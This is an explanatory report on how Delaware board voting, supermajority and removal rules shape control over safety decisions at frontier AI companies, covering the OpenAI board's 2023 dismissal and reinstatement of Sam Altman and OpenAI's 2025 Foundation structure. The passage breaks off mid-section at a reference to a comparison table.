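# How board seats, voting rules and removal powers decide who controls safety at frontier AI companies

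## How votes and board seats give control of a company

Corporate governance is the set of rules that determine who makes a company's decisions and who can replace them. It matters to AI safety because a few companies build the most capable AI systems, and those companies first decide whether to release a new model, delay it or restrict its use. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and Anthropic, the maker of Claude, have unusual structures that give people other than investors a say over who sits on the board. At SpaceX (which owns the AI developer xAI), Meta and Google's parent Alphabet, founders hold most of the votes.

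OpenAI and Anthropic are both Delaware companies, and Delaware's General Corporation Law is the usual starting point for American company law. Its rules are largely defaults that apply unless a company's own documents replace them. The more important document is the charter, formally the certificate of incorporation, which creates the classes of shares and sets their votes. The bylaws cover meetings, committees and procedure, and a bylaw that conflicts with the charter has no force.

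### From electors to the chief executive

In an ordinary company, shareholders elect the directors. The directors, acting as a board, appoint and dismiss the chief executive, who runs the company day to day. Under section 141(a) of the Delaware Code's *Directors and Officers* subchapter, the board manages the company's business or directs the people who manage it, unless the charter gives that job to someone else. Under section 142, the bylaws or the board determine how officers, including the chief executive, are chosen.

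Shareholders can normally control a company only through its directors. A shareholder with 90% of the votes who wanted a model withheld would have no right to instruct the engineers, or even the chief executive. The shareholder would have to elect directors who agreed, and those directors would then have to act. Eldon Klaassen was chief executive of Allegro Development and held a majority of its votes, but the board still dismissed him. He then signed a document meant to remove two directors and fill their seats, and went to court claiming that he was still chief executive. In *Klaassen v. Allegro*, the Delaware Court of Chancery, which specialises in company disputes, held that he could not challenge the dismissal.

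In 2015 the same court struck down a bylaw that let shareholders remove officers directly. According to Hodgson Russ' *Gorman v. Salamone*, a law firm's account of the case, the judge ruled that the bylaw would have kept directors from doing one of their most important jobs. A charter can give shareholders that power if it does so expressly.

Investors often elect the board of a young company. Venture capital firms usually insist on board seats (Fan and Nguyen, 2025, *Novel Corporate Governance Structures*), and they take preferred shares, which carry extra rights, in return for their money. Fan and Nguyen cite one startup in which a single investor held more than 65% of the stock and another whose founder ended up with 3%. Control of the board then gives investors influence over who runs the company and whether to sell it. OpenAI and Anthropic set out to weaken that influence. *Amoral Drift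 in AI Corporate Governance*, a chapter in the Harvard Law Review's 2025 survey of AI law, traces both companies' structures to a theory that a board insulated from shareholders would make safer decisions.

Delaware's statute has no separate category for safety. Legally, releasing a model is like any other product launch, and the chief executive or someone more junior decides on it unless the board has reserved the decision for itself. A board that objects can vote on the release directly or delegate the decision to a committee of directors. Under section 141(c), a committee may exercise nearly all of the board's authority, but it cannot change the bylaws or approve matters on which the statute requires a shareholder vote. If neither a vote nor a committee settles the matter, the directors can replace the chief executive with someone who will do as they wish. Fan and Nguyen want the law to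 require AI startups to have a board-level safety committee. Its members would still be directors, so whoever elects the directors would indirectly decide who sat on it.

Control of a board involves several separate votes. Directors vote on decisions and officers, electors vote to choose the directors, and there are further votes on the rules themselves. The voters and the required majority differ from one vote to the next. Klaassen, for example, was in a strong position to elect directors but still lost when the directors voted on him.

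### Votes by directors

Directors normally have one vote each. Under section 141(b), a board meeting needs a quorum, which by default is a majority of all the directors. A majority of those present decides. On a board of seven, four directors make a quorum and three of those four can pass a decision. Unless the charter forbids it, the bylaws may lower the quorum to as little as a third of the directors. Three directors could then meet, and two of them could act for the whole company. The charter or bylaws may also require more than a majority.

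Section 141(f) sets a stricter rule for acting without a meeting, requiring every director to consent in writing. One director who refuses can therefore force a meeting, but the others can still vote as they intended there.

Section 141(d) allows a charter to give some directors more votes than others, so a majority of seats may not hold a majority of votes. If four of seven directors have one vote each and the other three have two each, the three cast six of the ten votes and can outvote the four. The extra votes also apply in committees unless the company's documents provide otherwise.

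### Votes to choose or remove directors

Most of the election rules are in the Delaware Code's *Meetings, Elections, Voting and Notice* subchapter. Under section 211, shareholders elect directors at an annual meeting. Under section 216, directors need only a plurality, so the candidates with the most votes win even if they get less than half.

Each share carries one vote unless the charter provides otherwise. That exception, in section 212(a), allows companies to issue supervoting shares, which give their holder (usually a founder) more votes than the holder's economic stake would. If a founder owns 10% of a company in shares with ten votes each, and all other shares carry one vote, the founder has 100 votes for every 90 held by everyone else, or 52.6% of the total. With ten votes a share, a founder needs just over one eleventh of the shares for a majority. A listed company is a controlled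 company if one holder or group has more than half the votes for directors. Stock exchanges exempt controlled companies from some rules, including the requirement that most directors be independent, meaning that they are not managers and have no tie likely to compromise their judgment.

Under section 141(k), the holders of a majority of the shares entitled to vote can also remove any director, or the whole board, with or without cause (a serious fault such as misconduct). The majority is counted out of all eligible votes, not just those cast, so not voting has the same effect as voting against removal. Unless the charter forbids it, section 228 lets the holders of enough votes act without a meeting or prior notice by signing a written consent. Someone who holds most of the votes can therefore, in principle, dismiss an ordinary board in an afternoon. Klaassen tried to use this power.

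In an ordinary company, a majority of directors can outvote an obstructive colleague but cannot remove them. Only shareholders can do that, according to *Avoiding Tripwires*, a guide by the law firm Thompson Hine. The Court of Chancery has also applied this principle to indirect methods of removal. In *Kurtz v. Holbrook* (2010), described in Mondaq's *Removal of Directors of a Delaware Corporation*, the court struck down a proposed bylaw that would have reduced the size of the board.

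Sitting directors can usually fill both empty and new seats under section 223. At Airgas, an American supplier of industrial gases, shareholders voted the chief executive, Peter McCausland, off the board on September 15, 2010. Eight days later, the company enlarged its board from nine seats to ten and reappointed him, according to a footnote by Justice Ridgely (2010) in *Airgas, Inc. v. Air Products and Chemicals, Inc.*

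Companies can make directors harder to remove by staggering the board. Under section 141(d), a company may divide its directors into up to three groups. With three groups, one stands for election each year and each director serves three years. Shareholders can then remove a director only for cause, unless the charter provides otherwise. If a board has nine seats and three are up for election each year, even a shareholder with most of the votes needs two annual meetings to win a majority of the seats.

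A charter may also give one class of shares the right to elect particular directors. Under the last sentence of section 141(k), only the holders of that class can then remove those directors without cause. If one of those seats falls vacant, the remaining directors elected by that class fill it by default under section 223. These sections do not tie the number of seats to the money the class has at stake. OpenAI's Class N shares and Anthropic's Class T stock both use that freedom.

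### Votes to change the rules

Shareholders can amend the bylaws under section 109 of the Delaware General Corporation Law. The charter may also give directors this power, as Airgas's did, but shareholders still keep it.

Changing the charter is harder because no one group can normally do it alone. Section 242, in the Delaware Code's *Amendment of Certificate of Incorporation; Changes in Capital and Capital Stock* subchapter, requires the board to propose the amendment and declare it advisable. Holders of a majority of all the outstanding votes must then approve it. If the amendment would damage the special rights of one class of shares, a majority of that class must also agree. For example, a class with the right to elect four directors can veto an amendment that would remove that right, even if every other shareholder supports it. When a listed company wants to change the number of shares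 it may issue, it can be enough that more votes are cast for the change than against it.

Section 102(b)(4) allows a charter to require a supermajority, meaning a set share of the votes above one half, from shareholders or directors. Under Section 242(b)(4), the company can repeal or alter that requirement only by the same supermajority. This protection does not cover a supermajority requirement that appears only in the bylaws, so anyone relying on one needs to know who can amend the bylaws and by what vote.

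### Boards that choose their own successors

A nonprofit corporation has "members" instead of shareholders. Under Delaware's default rules, if neither the charter nor the bylaws define the members, section 102(a)(4) treats whoever is entitled to vote for the board as members. Many nonprofits have a self-perpetuating board, whose directors choose their own successors, so under this rule the directors are also the members. Section 141(j) applies the shareholder removal rule to members, so a majority of the directors, acting as members, can remove a colleague with or without cause. They may not even need a meeting. Directors can act without a meeting only if all of them sign, but members can use section 228, which requires only as many signatures as the votes they would have needed at a meeting.

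A company's charter can override nearly all of these default rules, so the members of such a board may or may not be able to remove one another. Where the defaults apply, the directors hold every vote. On a board of seven, any four could dismiss the chief executive, remove the other three directors and choose their replacements. They could also rewrite the charter, since section 242(b)(3) requires only a majority of a nonprofit's governing body unless the charter adds a further approval. OpenAI's board was a nonprofit board when it dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023.

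*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* notes that a nonprofit's directors owe their duties to its charitable purpose, and that typically only the directors themselves and the state attorney general can sue to enforce those duties. Outsiders therefore have little standing to object. This structure protects the mission well from shareholder pressure, since a nonprofit has no shareholders, but protects it much less from a faction on the board.

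### What a public benefit corporation changes

OpenAI's operating company and Anthropic are both public benefit corporations (PBCs), a type of for-profit company. PBC status does not by itself change how directors are elected or removed, but it does change what they must consider when they vote. Section 365, in the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter, requires them to balance the shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects, and a public benefit named in the charter. Anthropic's charter commits the company to developing and maintaining advanced AI responsibly, so that humanity gains from it in the long run.

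The duty is loose, since a director can satisfy it with any informed, disinterested decision that at least some people of ordinary, sound judgment would approve. Only shareholders can sue over the balance, not the people who benefit from the mission. Those suing must together own at least 2% of the shares or, if the company is listed, shares worth $2 million where that is less. At a listed company worth $100 billion, they therefore need $2 million of stock instead of $2 billion. This lets more shareholders sue, but shareholders are not the people most likely to complain that a company put profit ahead of safety.

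In July 2026 the Court of Chancery addressed for the first time how the balancing duty applies when control of a company changes hands. Shareholders of MPower Financing, a PBC, had sued after its board approved a financing that gave control to two of its largest lenders. The court held that directors of a PBC do not have to get the highest value for shareholders in such a deal, according to the law firm Wachtell Lipton (2026). The shareholders lost because they could not overcome the statutory protection for directors (Morrison Foerster, *Delaware Court of Chancery Examines Fiduciary Duties*, 2026).

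The ruling is useful to a board that wants to turn down money for the sake of safety, but it would be just as useful to one that put money ahead of safety. Before the ruling, legal scholars were sceptical of the PBC form, partly because courts already seldom second-guess directors of ordinary companies who make business decisions with care and without conflicts of interest. This evidence suggests that the PBC form permits directors to choose caution but does very little to make them choose it, and that who the directors are matters a good deal more.

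### The arithmetic of a threshold

Suppose a body has *n* equal votes and a decision requires at least a share *q* of them. The number of votes needed, *m*, is the smallest whole number not below *qn*. Opponents need *n* − *m* + 1 votes to block the decision, because that leaves fewer than *m* votes in favor. This number is the blocking minority, though at a threshold of one half it may itself be a majority. An ordinary majority means *more* than half, so a board of six needs four votes, whereas the formula with *q* = ½ gives three. If the number of seats is odd, the formula gives the correct majority.

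On a hypothetical board of seven, a trust fills four seats and investors fill three. In this example, everyone attends, each voting threshold is a share of all seven seats, and directors side with whoever chose them.

| Required share | Votes needed | Votes that block | The trust's four directors | The investors' three directors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One half | 4 | 4 | Decide alone | Cannot block |
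| Two thirds | 5 | 3 | Need one more vote | Can block |
| 75% | 6 | 2 | Need two more votes | Can block with a vote to spare |

The trust has a board majority in every row, but that majority produces the outcome its trustees want only in the top row.

Now suppose the charter requires two thirds of the directors to dismiss the chief executive. The trust's directors believe that the chief executive is rushing out a dangerous model and want a replacement. They have four of the seven votes and need five, so the investors' three directors can keep the chief executive in office. Suppose instead that the charter requires two thirds to release a model. The trust's directors can then stop the release even if one of them changes sides, because three votes are enough to block it. A supermajority rule favours whoever prefers the outcome of a failed vote, so the wording of the question can matter more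 than the size of the threshold.

A high threshold also gives little protection if a lower vote can replace the directors. Suppose that all seven directors stand for ordinary election, with no special classes and no staggering, and that the trust holds 51% of the shareholders' votes. The charter still requires five directors to dismiss the chief executive. The trust can remove the three directors who oppose the dismissal by written consent, fill their seats with its own candidates, and win the board vote seven to nil without changing the two-thirds rule. If a separate class of shares had elected those three directors, the trust could not have removed them without cause.

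The trust might still have been able to add seats, unless the charter fixed their number. Under section 141(b), the bylaws otherwise set the number of directors or the method of fixing it. If the trust's four directors could amend the bylaws by simple majority and fill any new seats, two more seats would give the trust's side a two-thirds majority, with six votes out of nine. To meet a 75% threshold, it would need five more seats, for nine votes out of twelve.

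Courts sometimes stop people from getting round a voting threshold with a smaller vote, and Airgas is the leading example. Air Products, a rival company, was trying to buy Airgas against the wishes of its board. Airgas had a staggered board of nine, and its charter required 67% of all the voting power to remove a director without cause. In September 2010 Air Products won the three seats up for election that year. Shareholders also passed a bylaw it had proposed, which moved the next annual meeting forward to January, only four months away. Air Products could then have contested three more seats and, by winning them, gained a majority of the original nine. The bylaw received about 38.3 million votes, which was 51.8% of the votes cast but only 45.8% of all the voting power. Reaching 67% would have required about 56 million votes.

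The Court of Chancery upheld the bylaw in October, but the Delaware Supreme Court reversed that decision in November. Ridgely wrote that cutting eight months from the directors' terms amounted to removing them without cause. Air Products did not have the 67% needed to do that. The charter did not explicitly say that a term lasted three full years. The court inferred this from earlier cases and from how other large companies with similar wording described their directors' terms.

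## The OpenAI board's removal of Sam Altman in November 2023

Air Products failed at Airgas because it lacked votes. In November 2023, four of OpenAI's six directors had enough votes to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman, and no investor could vote to stop them. Even so, Altman was chief executive again five days later, and three of the four directors were leaving the board.

### A business under a nonprofit board

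Altman, Elon Musk, Greg Brockman and others founded OpenAI in 2015 as a nonprofit funded by donations. Musk left the board in 2018. The directors concluded that donations would not cover their plans, and in 2019 they moved the business and its staff into a for-profit subsidiary, OpenAI Global, LLC, which could sell stakes to investors. Microsoft first invested $1 billion. According to Fried and Reiter (2026) in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, it eventually held 49% of the subsidiary in return for a commitment of up to $13 billion. The nonprofit, employees and other investors shared the remaining 51%.

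These stakes gave investors a claim on profits up to a cap, which could be as high as 100 times the money invested. Anything above the cap went to the nonprofit. Investors had no vote for the nonprofit's board, which controlled the subsidiary. They were warned that the mission took precedence over profit and that it would be wise to view their money "in the spirit of a donation". The mission was to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work, and to make it safe and beneficial to all of humanity.

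The subsidiary's operating agreement was private, so investors may have had smaller contractual rights that outsiders don't know about. But they could not elect or remove the nonprofit's directors, because its bylaws reserved that power for the directors themselves.

### What the bylaws required

Those bylaws took effect in January 2016, and OpenAI's *Initial Registration Form* (2017), a filing with California's charity regulator, includes them in full. OpenAI may have amended them before 2023, though Fried and Reiter still cite the filing for the directors' power over one another. As under Delaware's default rules, the directors are the nonprofit's only "members". Only members can elect directors, remove them or change the bylaws. (The 2015 charter says that the nonprofit has no members, but neither document gives anyone except the directors a vote.)

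For the six directors of November 2023, the rules worked out as follows.

| Decision | Voting as | At a meeting that all six attend | Without a meeting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dismiss the chief executive | Directors | Four votes | All six signatures |
| Remove a director | Members | Four votes | Four signatures |
| Amend the bylaws | Members | Four votes | Four signatures |

The chief executive and any director could be dismissed without cause. Four directors made a quorum, and if four or five attended, three votes were enough to pass a decision. But every director had to receive at least 48 hours' notice of a board meeting.

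That notice rule mattered because Altman and Brockman both sat on the board. A meeting to dismiss Altman would have given them two days' warning, and a written decision by the directors would have needed their signatures. Acting as members, however, the other four could remove both men from the board by signing a document, without telling them first. The four would then have been the whole board and could have dismissed Altman as chief executive by signing a written decision.

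Field (2026), in *Mira Murati's deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman's ouster*, reports that on November 16, 2023, the four signed a document that ended Altman's employment and made the chief technology officer, Mira Murati, interim chief executive. Under the 2016 bylaws, the document would have counted as a board decision only if Altman and Brockman had already lost their seats.

### Four votes out of six

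Besides Altman and Brockman, who chaired the board, the directors were Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist; Helen Toner, an AI researcher at Georgetown University; Adam D'Angelo, a former Facebook executive; and Tasha McCauley, a scientist at the RAND Corporation. Altman and Brockman were unlikely to vote to remove Altman, so all four of the others had to support his removal. Four votes out of six would also have met the two-thirds threshold that OpenAI has since adopted for dismissing its chief executive.

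In October 2025, Sutskever gave sworn evidence for Musk's lawsuit against Altman and OpenAI. In the *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*, he says that he had considered proposing Altman's removal for at least a year, but that it was not feasible until most of the board was "not obviously friendly with Sam". That happened when several directors left in quick succession for different reasons, which shows that vacancies on a self-perpetuating board can shift control without anyone voting for the change.

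The three independent directors then asked Sutskever for evidence. He sent them a 52-page memo by email that disappeared after it was read. He did not send it to Altman because he thought Altman would find a way to end the discussions. The memo accused Altman of a consistent pattern of lying and of setting executives against one another. Most of the screenshots in it came from Murati.

### Five days in November

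At noon on Friday, November 17, the directors told Altman on a video call that he was no longer chief executive or a director. They had used both of their formal powers, one over board seats and the other over officers. Brockman, who was not on the call, lost the chair and, according to Fortune (2023), his board seat. The directors wanted him to stay as an employee, but he resigned that day.

Microsoft learned of Altman's dismissal only minutes before the public did. The rest of OpenAI's management learned of it from the announcement, according to *The CEO Is O̶u̶t̶ In*, a newsletter's timeline of the week, and the board did not notify the other investors. None of these parties had a vote, and the bylaws did not entitle them to notice.

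Over the weekend, Microsoft publicly reaffirmed its partnership with OpenAI while privately pushing for Altman's return. The venture capital firm Thrive Capital also pushed for his return. OpenAI's executives negotiated directly with the board. At one meeting, they gave the directors 30 minutes to explain the dismissal or resign, and said the executive team would otherwise quit, according to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of later reporting. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told the directors that their duties could not include letting the company die.

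One director, Toner according to Sutskever's testimony, answered that destroying the company could be consistent with the mission. The remark has some basis in law, because the directors owed their duties to the nonprofit's purpose and were not obliged to preserve the investors' money. Sutskever could imagine an extreme case in which she would be right, but he did not think this was one.

The directors also discussed merging OpenAI with Anthropic, whose leaders would have taken over. Sutskever remembered a call that weekend with Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and its president, Daniela Amodei, but did not know which side had approached the other first. He opposed the idea, while the other directors were "a lot more supportive", and the talks ended very quickly because Anthropic raised practical obstacles. As members, the directors also held the vote on any merger of the nonprofit,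 so they could have tried to approve one without consulting investors.

On Sunday, November 19, the board used its power over officers again. Murati had been trying to rehire Altman and Brockman, and the directors replaced her with Emmett Shear, a former chief executive of the streaming site Twitch. They told staff that they stood by their decision to remove Altman. Microsoft responded by announcing that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI research team there, and its chief executive, Satya Nadella, offered to hire the rest of OpenAI's employees. Microsoft did not need its 49% stake to make these job offers, and a rival with enough money and computing power could have made them too.

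On Monday about 700 of OpenAI's 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the board resigned and Altman came back. The number later passed 750, by Field's count. Murati's name came first, and Sutskever signed too. On what was now a four-member board, Toner, McCauley and D'Angelo could still outvote him three to one, and the bylaws allowed them to remove him. But their majority gave them much less power if nearly everyone who built the models was about to leave.

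The board agreed to rehire Altman on November 21, and the news became public the next day. Sutskever, Toner and McCauley left the board, and D'Angelo stayed. Bret Taylor, a technology executive, and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, joined him. Microsoft gained the right to send a non-voting observer to board meetings. Altman did not regain his board seat until March 2024.

Nobody had formally overruled the old board. Under the bylaws, only the sitting directors could elect new directors or reappoint the chief executive, so the directors who gave in also had to approve the terms.

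The change in the board's membership affected safety. Rosie Campbell, who worked on AI safety at OpenAI until the end of 2024, testified that the new directors lacked "the same kind of safety experience" as the old ones, according to Piedmont Exedra. Two of OpenAI's safety teams, including her own, had closed by the time she left. Fried and Reiter conclude that the dismissal probably worked against the board's own aims. However, the change of directors may explain only part of what happened, because the teams closed some months after the new board took over and Campbell also described a shift towards commercial products throughout her time at OpenAI.

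### Why the directors dismissed him

The only reason OpenAI (2023) gave on the day was that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with the board. It gave no examples. In their message to staff on Sunday, the directors added that his lack of transparency had undermined their ability to supervise the company.

Taylor and Summers then formed a special committee and hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. In the summary OpenAI published in March 2024, the firm attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in the relationship between Altman and the board. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI's Altman Returns to Board After Probe Clears Him* (2024) reports that the firm found the dismissal did not arise from concerns about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances. The firm also found that the board had acted within its broad discretion, but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate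 removal". Taylor told reporters that the previous board had acted in good faith, according to the Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI has 'full confidence' in CEO Sam Altman after investigation* (2024).

OpenAI did not release the full report, so outsiders cannot check how the lawyers distinguished a loss of trust from concerns about safety. The firm also worked for a board that had taken office as part of the deal to bring Altman back. Still, a review designed only to please Altman would be unlikely to have found that the people who dismissed him did not act in bad faith.

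Toner, a former director, testified that the board removed Altman over a pattern of behaviour, not a single event, according to Fortune (2026). The board had learned of ChatGPT's release only after it happened. Some directors were surprised to discover that Altman personally owned the $175 million OpenAI Startup Fund, though he said he did not benefit from it. McCauley, another former director, described lies, resistance to oversight and complaints from senior staff. She said the directors doubted whether they could trust what Altman told them, at a time when the stakes for AI safety were about to get much higher.

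Murati said that her own concerns about Altman were "completely management related", although she also testified that he told different people opposite things, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). Sutskever testified that Altman's conduct was "not conducive to safe AGI", according to Republic World's *OpenAI Showdown*. Altman denied that he had lost his job for lying and blamed miscommunication and a breakdown in trust, as The Mendocino Voice reported from the trial.

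These accounts conflict less than they seem to. The dispute seems to have been about trust, and WilmerHale may well be right that no particular product prompted the dismissal. But trust mattered for safety because most of the directors did not work at OpenAI and relied on its chief executive to tell them what it was building and how it had tested it. If they could not believe him, they could not oversee safety, whether or not any model was dangerous at the time.

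The evidence for one safety complaint against Altman is weak. Sutskever's memo said that Altman had misled Murati about whether GPT-4 Turbo, a model released that month, needed to go before the company's deployment safety board. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School hired as an expert by Musk's lawyers, assumed the allegation was true and testified that a nonprofit board could not accept the release of a model without a safety review, followed by false statements about it, even if the model turned out to be safe. Sutskever admitted under questioning that he had heard the allegation secondhand from Murati, had never asked Kwon, whose advice was at issue, and did not know whether the model had gone through the review.

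Sutskever still had a financial stake in OpenAI, which had grown in value, and thought the company was probably paying his lawyers. These interests make his criticism of Altman somewhat more credible and his criticism of the old board somewhat less so.

On May 18, 2026, the jury in Musk's lawsuit found that he had brought his claims too late, so it did not have to decide whether Altman had misled his directors.

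### Employees as an extra set of shareholders

The idea of *amoral drift* helps explain how the board lost despite holding all the votes. The economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales use the term for how listed companies gradually give up social commitments under market pressure. In their account, the pressure comes through shareholders, who may sell to a buyer with fewer scruples. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* argues that OpenAI guarded against shareholders but left itself vulnerable to "superstakeholders", meaning employees and suppliers who hold large financial stakes and whom the company cannot do without.

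The argument is that a young AI company needs scarce engineers and enormous computing power but lacks the cash to pay for them, so it pays partly in equity. Its engineers and main supplier then want what shareholders want, and they can put more pressure on a board than ordinary shareholders, who can usually only vote, sue or sell. Engineers can leave, and in 2023 other companies were eager to hire them. Microsoft supplied OpenAI's servers, and Altman once said the company's work would be effectively paralysed without them. Taking votes away from investors doesn't stop engineers from leaving or a supplier from withholding servers.

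Employees had a lot of money at stake. Thrive Capital bought shares from them in a sale that closed in February 2024 and valued OpenAI at $80 billion, up from $29 billion the year before. If the number of shares had stayed the same, a holding worth $1 million at the earlier price would have sold for about $2.8 million. After the dismissal, outside investors considered valuing the company's equity at zero and began to pull out of deals to buy employees' shares, which employees had few other chances to sell.

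The events support the part of this argument about leverage. Employees threatened in the letter to quit, and Microsoft's offer to hire them made the threat credible. No bylaw could have prevented the letter or the offer.

The signers' motives are harder to confirm, because the letter would have appealed both to employees protecting their wealth and to those protecting the mission. Campbell signed it and later left because she could no longer find the safety work she wanted to do. She told the jury that she had signed because she feared OpenAI's staff would otherwise end up at Microsoft, which she thought would care even less about safety, according to a press report carried by Sarkariforms. Sutskever testified that he was not worried about his equity that weekend and signed to keep the company from being destroyed. However, few witnesses would tell a jury that they had signed for the money,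 and these are only two of the more than 700 people who signed.

The threat was also an odd way to protect equity, because anyone who carried it out would have helped make their own OpenAI shares worthless, unless Microsoft made up the loss. It made financial sense mainly as a bluff, or for people who thought their shares were already lost.

The right remedy depends on employees' motives. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* suggests paying staff in shares that depend on meeting safety goals. That might restrain employees who want a higher share price, but it would have done little about those who, like Campbell, believed that bringing Altman back was the safer course.

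### The case that the board handled it badly

Many of the people involved blamed the way the board carried out the removal. Atkins (2026) reports in *OpenAI Ouster About Governance, Not Bad Counsel, Pros Say* that witnesses at the trial said the directors had followed bad legal advice, while outside experts thought poor governance was the more likely cause. Sutskever called the process "rushed" and attributed this to the board's inexperience. WilmerHale found that the directors had acted on a shortened timetable, without a full inquiry and without giving Altman a chance to respond. It also found that they had not foreseen that his dismissal would destabilise the company.

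The details support this view. Sutskever's memo named colleagues the directors might want to interview. He did not speak to several of the people it mentioned, and did not recall the directors discussing whether to speak to them. He had expected employees not to "feel strongly either way".

The board's choice of Murati as interim chief executive went wrong almost at once. Toner testified that Murati's complaints had been a significant factor in the decision to remove Altman, but that Murati was then unwilling to tell her own team so. Murati did not want to serve unless the board could "legitimize" what it had done. Toner thought Murati was waiting to see which way the wind would blow and "didn't realize that she was the wind". The board would have been in a much stronger position on Friday afternoon if it had secured Murati's public support beforehand.

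Some of the haste came from the voting rules. The directors had four votes and needed all of them. Consulting staff, investors or Altman himself would have given Altman time to win over one of the four, as Sutskever feared. With a fifth vote, they could have taken more risks and prepared more openly.

By noon on Friday, Altman and Brockman were off the board. The remaining directors no longer needed to keep their plans secret and could have explained their reasons in detail that afternoon. According to the employees' letter, they never provided written evidence, despite many requests. Some staff might have stayed loyal to Altman whatever the directors said, but the directors gave the rest very little reason to support them.

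In an article that Time quoted in May 2024, Toner and McCauley wrote that self-regulation by AI companies would prove unenforceable without outside oversight, especially under the pressure of huge profits, and that governments had to play an active role. They have an obvious interest in blaming self-regulation rather than their own handling of the dismissal. But their experience supports part of their argument, because they had the legal power to dismiss a chief executive they did not trust and no way to make the company's employees accept the decision.

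## OpenAI since October 2025: a foundation that appoints the company's directors

The directors who dismissed Altman sat on the board of a nonprofit that managed the whole business. In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to end that arrangement. A new public benefit corporation would run the business, and the nonprofit would do charitable work in health care, education and science, with no more control over the company than any other minority shareholder. But OpenAI's nonprofit is a Delaware corporation with its headquarters in California, and the attorneys general of both states supervise charities. In 2025, after pressure from both attorneys general, OpenAI agreed to keep the nonprofit in control.

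The new structure took effect on October 28, 2025. OpenAI calls the change a recapitalization, because it replaced the old capped claims on profit with ordinary shares. The nonprofit is now the OpenAI Foundation, and the business is OpenAI Group PBC. According to OpenAI's web page *Our structure*, the Foundation started with 26% of the company, worth about $130 billion. Microsoft had roughly 27%, and current and former employees and other investors had the remaining 47%.

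OpenAI's memorandum of understanding with California Attorney General Rob Bonta (2025) sets out the terms of control, as does a statement of no objection from Delaware Attorney General Kathy Jennings. Her conditions are similar and appear in the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025).

### Appointing and removing the company's directors

The Foundation controls the company through Class N common stock, a separate class of shares that only it holds, rather than through its 26% stake. As long as it holds the Class N shares, the Foundation's board has the sole power to appoint the company's directors. Bracy (2026), in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status*, points out that the Foundation could sell its whole 26% and still control the company's board. The Foundation could also give up the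 Class N shares, and the memorandum leaves that decision to the Foundation's directors.

The Foundation can also remove the company's directors, but the memorandum omits the word "sole" for this power, and the company's charter gives shareholders a removal vote too. According to Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), by a former OpenAI employee and members of two advocacy groups, a two-thirds vote of the shareholders can remove a director, but shareholders other than the Foundation cannot remove more than a third of the board in any twelve months.

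Under Delaware's default rule, only the Foundation could have removed these directors without cause. OpenAI's charter therefore gives the other shareholders a power they would otherwise lack, presumably to offer investors some protection.

The shareholders' power to remove directors would be hard to use. If votes followed the stakes of October 2025, removal would take 66.7% of the votes, or about nine tenths of the 74% held by shareholders other than the Foundation. Microsoft would have to agree, since the rest of those shareholders held only 47%. On a board of nine, the shareholders could remove three directors in a year, and the Foundation alone would choose the replacements. Unless the charter forbids it, the Foundation could even reappoint the same people, much as Airgas's board brought back McCausland.

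Investors cannot take over the board this way, but they can threaten individual directors with removal. Not For Private Gain raises the concern that they would target directors who seemed too devoted to the mission. The Foundation's main defence is its ordinary shares. If it sold them, it could still appoint directors, but the other shareholders could remove those directors more easily. If its stake fell to 10%, they would need about 74% of their combined shares to remove a director, instead of 90%. If it sold everything, they would need two thirds.

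### Changes that need the Foundation's consent

The power to appoint directors would be worth little if those directors could rewrite the rules. Under the memorandum, the company needs the Foundation's prior written approval to:

- amend its corporate governance guidelines;
- amend the article of its charter that states the mission;
- agree to or complete a "deemed liquidation event" (typically a merger or a sale of the company) or a sale of material assets;
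- issue more Class N shares;
- create or issue shares that can vote in the election of directors, apart from some Class B shares, such as those it issues in acquisitions;
- change its charter or bylaws in a way that disproportionately harms the holder of the Class N shares, including through a merger.

These vetoes protect the Foundation against the company, but the Foundation's board could still consent to a change that harms the mission, and the attorneys general wanted some warning before it did. The Foundation must give California's attorney general at least 21 days' written notice before it consents to a change of control, a change to the company's mission, or a charter amendment that would end its sole right to appoint directors or materially reduce its Class N rights. It must also give notice before it agrees to move either headquarters out of California. The 21 days start only once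 the notice contains all the material facts, and the attorney general can hire experts at the Foundation's expense.

The attorney general receives notice of a proposal but cannot veto it. An attorney general who objected would have to persuade the Foundation to drop the proposal or go to court, and three weeks is not long to prepare a case about a company of this size. The threat of a lawsuit is still credible, because the San Francisco Superior Court can hear disputes over the memorandum and OpenAI cannot end the agreement without the attorney general's written consent.

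The attorneys general have less direct power over the company than over the Foundation. Under Delaware law, the attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are all of humanity. Not For Private Gain argues that the attorneys general could therefore act if the Foundation's directors allowed a dangerous release for commercial reasons, or appointed or kept company directors who undermined the mission. Members of the Foundation's Mission & Strategy Committee must be available to meet the California attorney general's office twice a year, and senior people from the company must be available every quarter. No private investor or member of the public has a comparable right to question the Foundation.

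### Two thirds to dismiss the chief executive

According to Shopifreaks' *OpenAI changed its bylaws in 2025* (2026), the company's bylaws now require the votes of two thirds of its nonemployee directors to dismiss the chief executive. Before October 2025, a simple majority of the nonprofit's board could do so. The rule came to light during Musk's lawsuit, where the court documents in May 2026 included an analysis of the bylaws by Schizer, the law professor who testified for Musk.

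The company's board has nine directors: Taylor (the chair), D'Angelo, Altman, Sue Desmond-Hellmann, Paul Nakasone, Adebayo Ogunlesi, Nicole Seligman, David Vélez and Robin Vince. Altman is the only employee. A dismissal needs two thirds of the other eight directors, which rounds up to six votes, so three directors can block it. The table compares this with the board before Vélez and Vince joined in July 2026, and with the nonprofit board of November 2023 if the same rule had applied.

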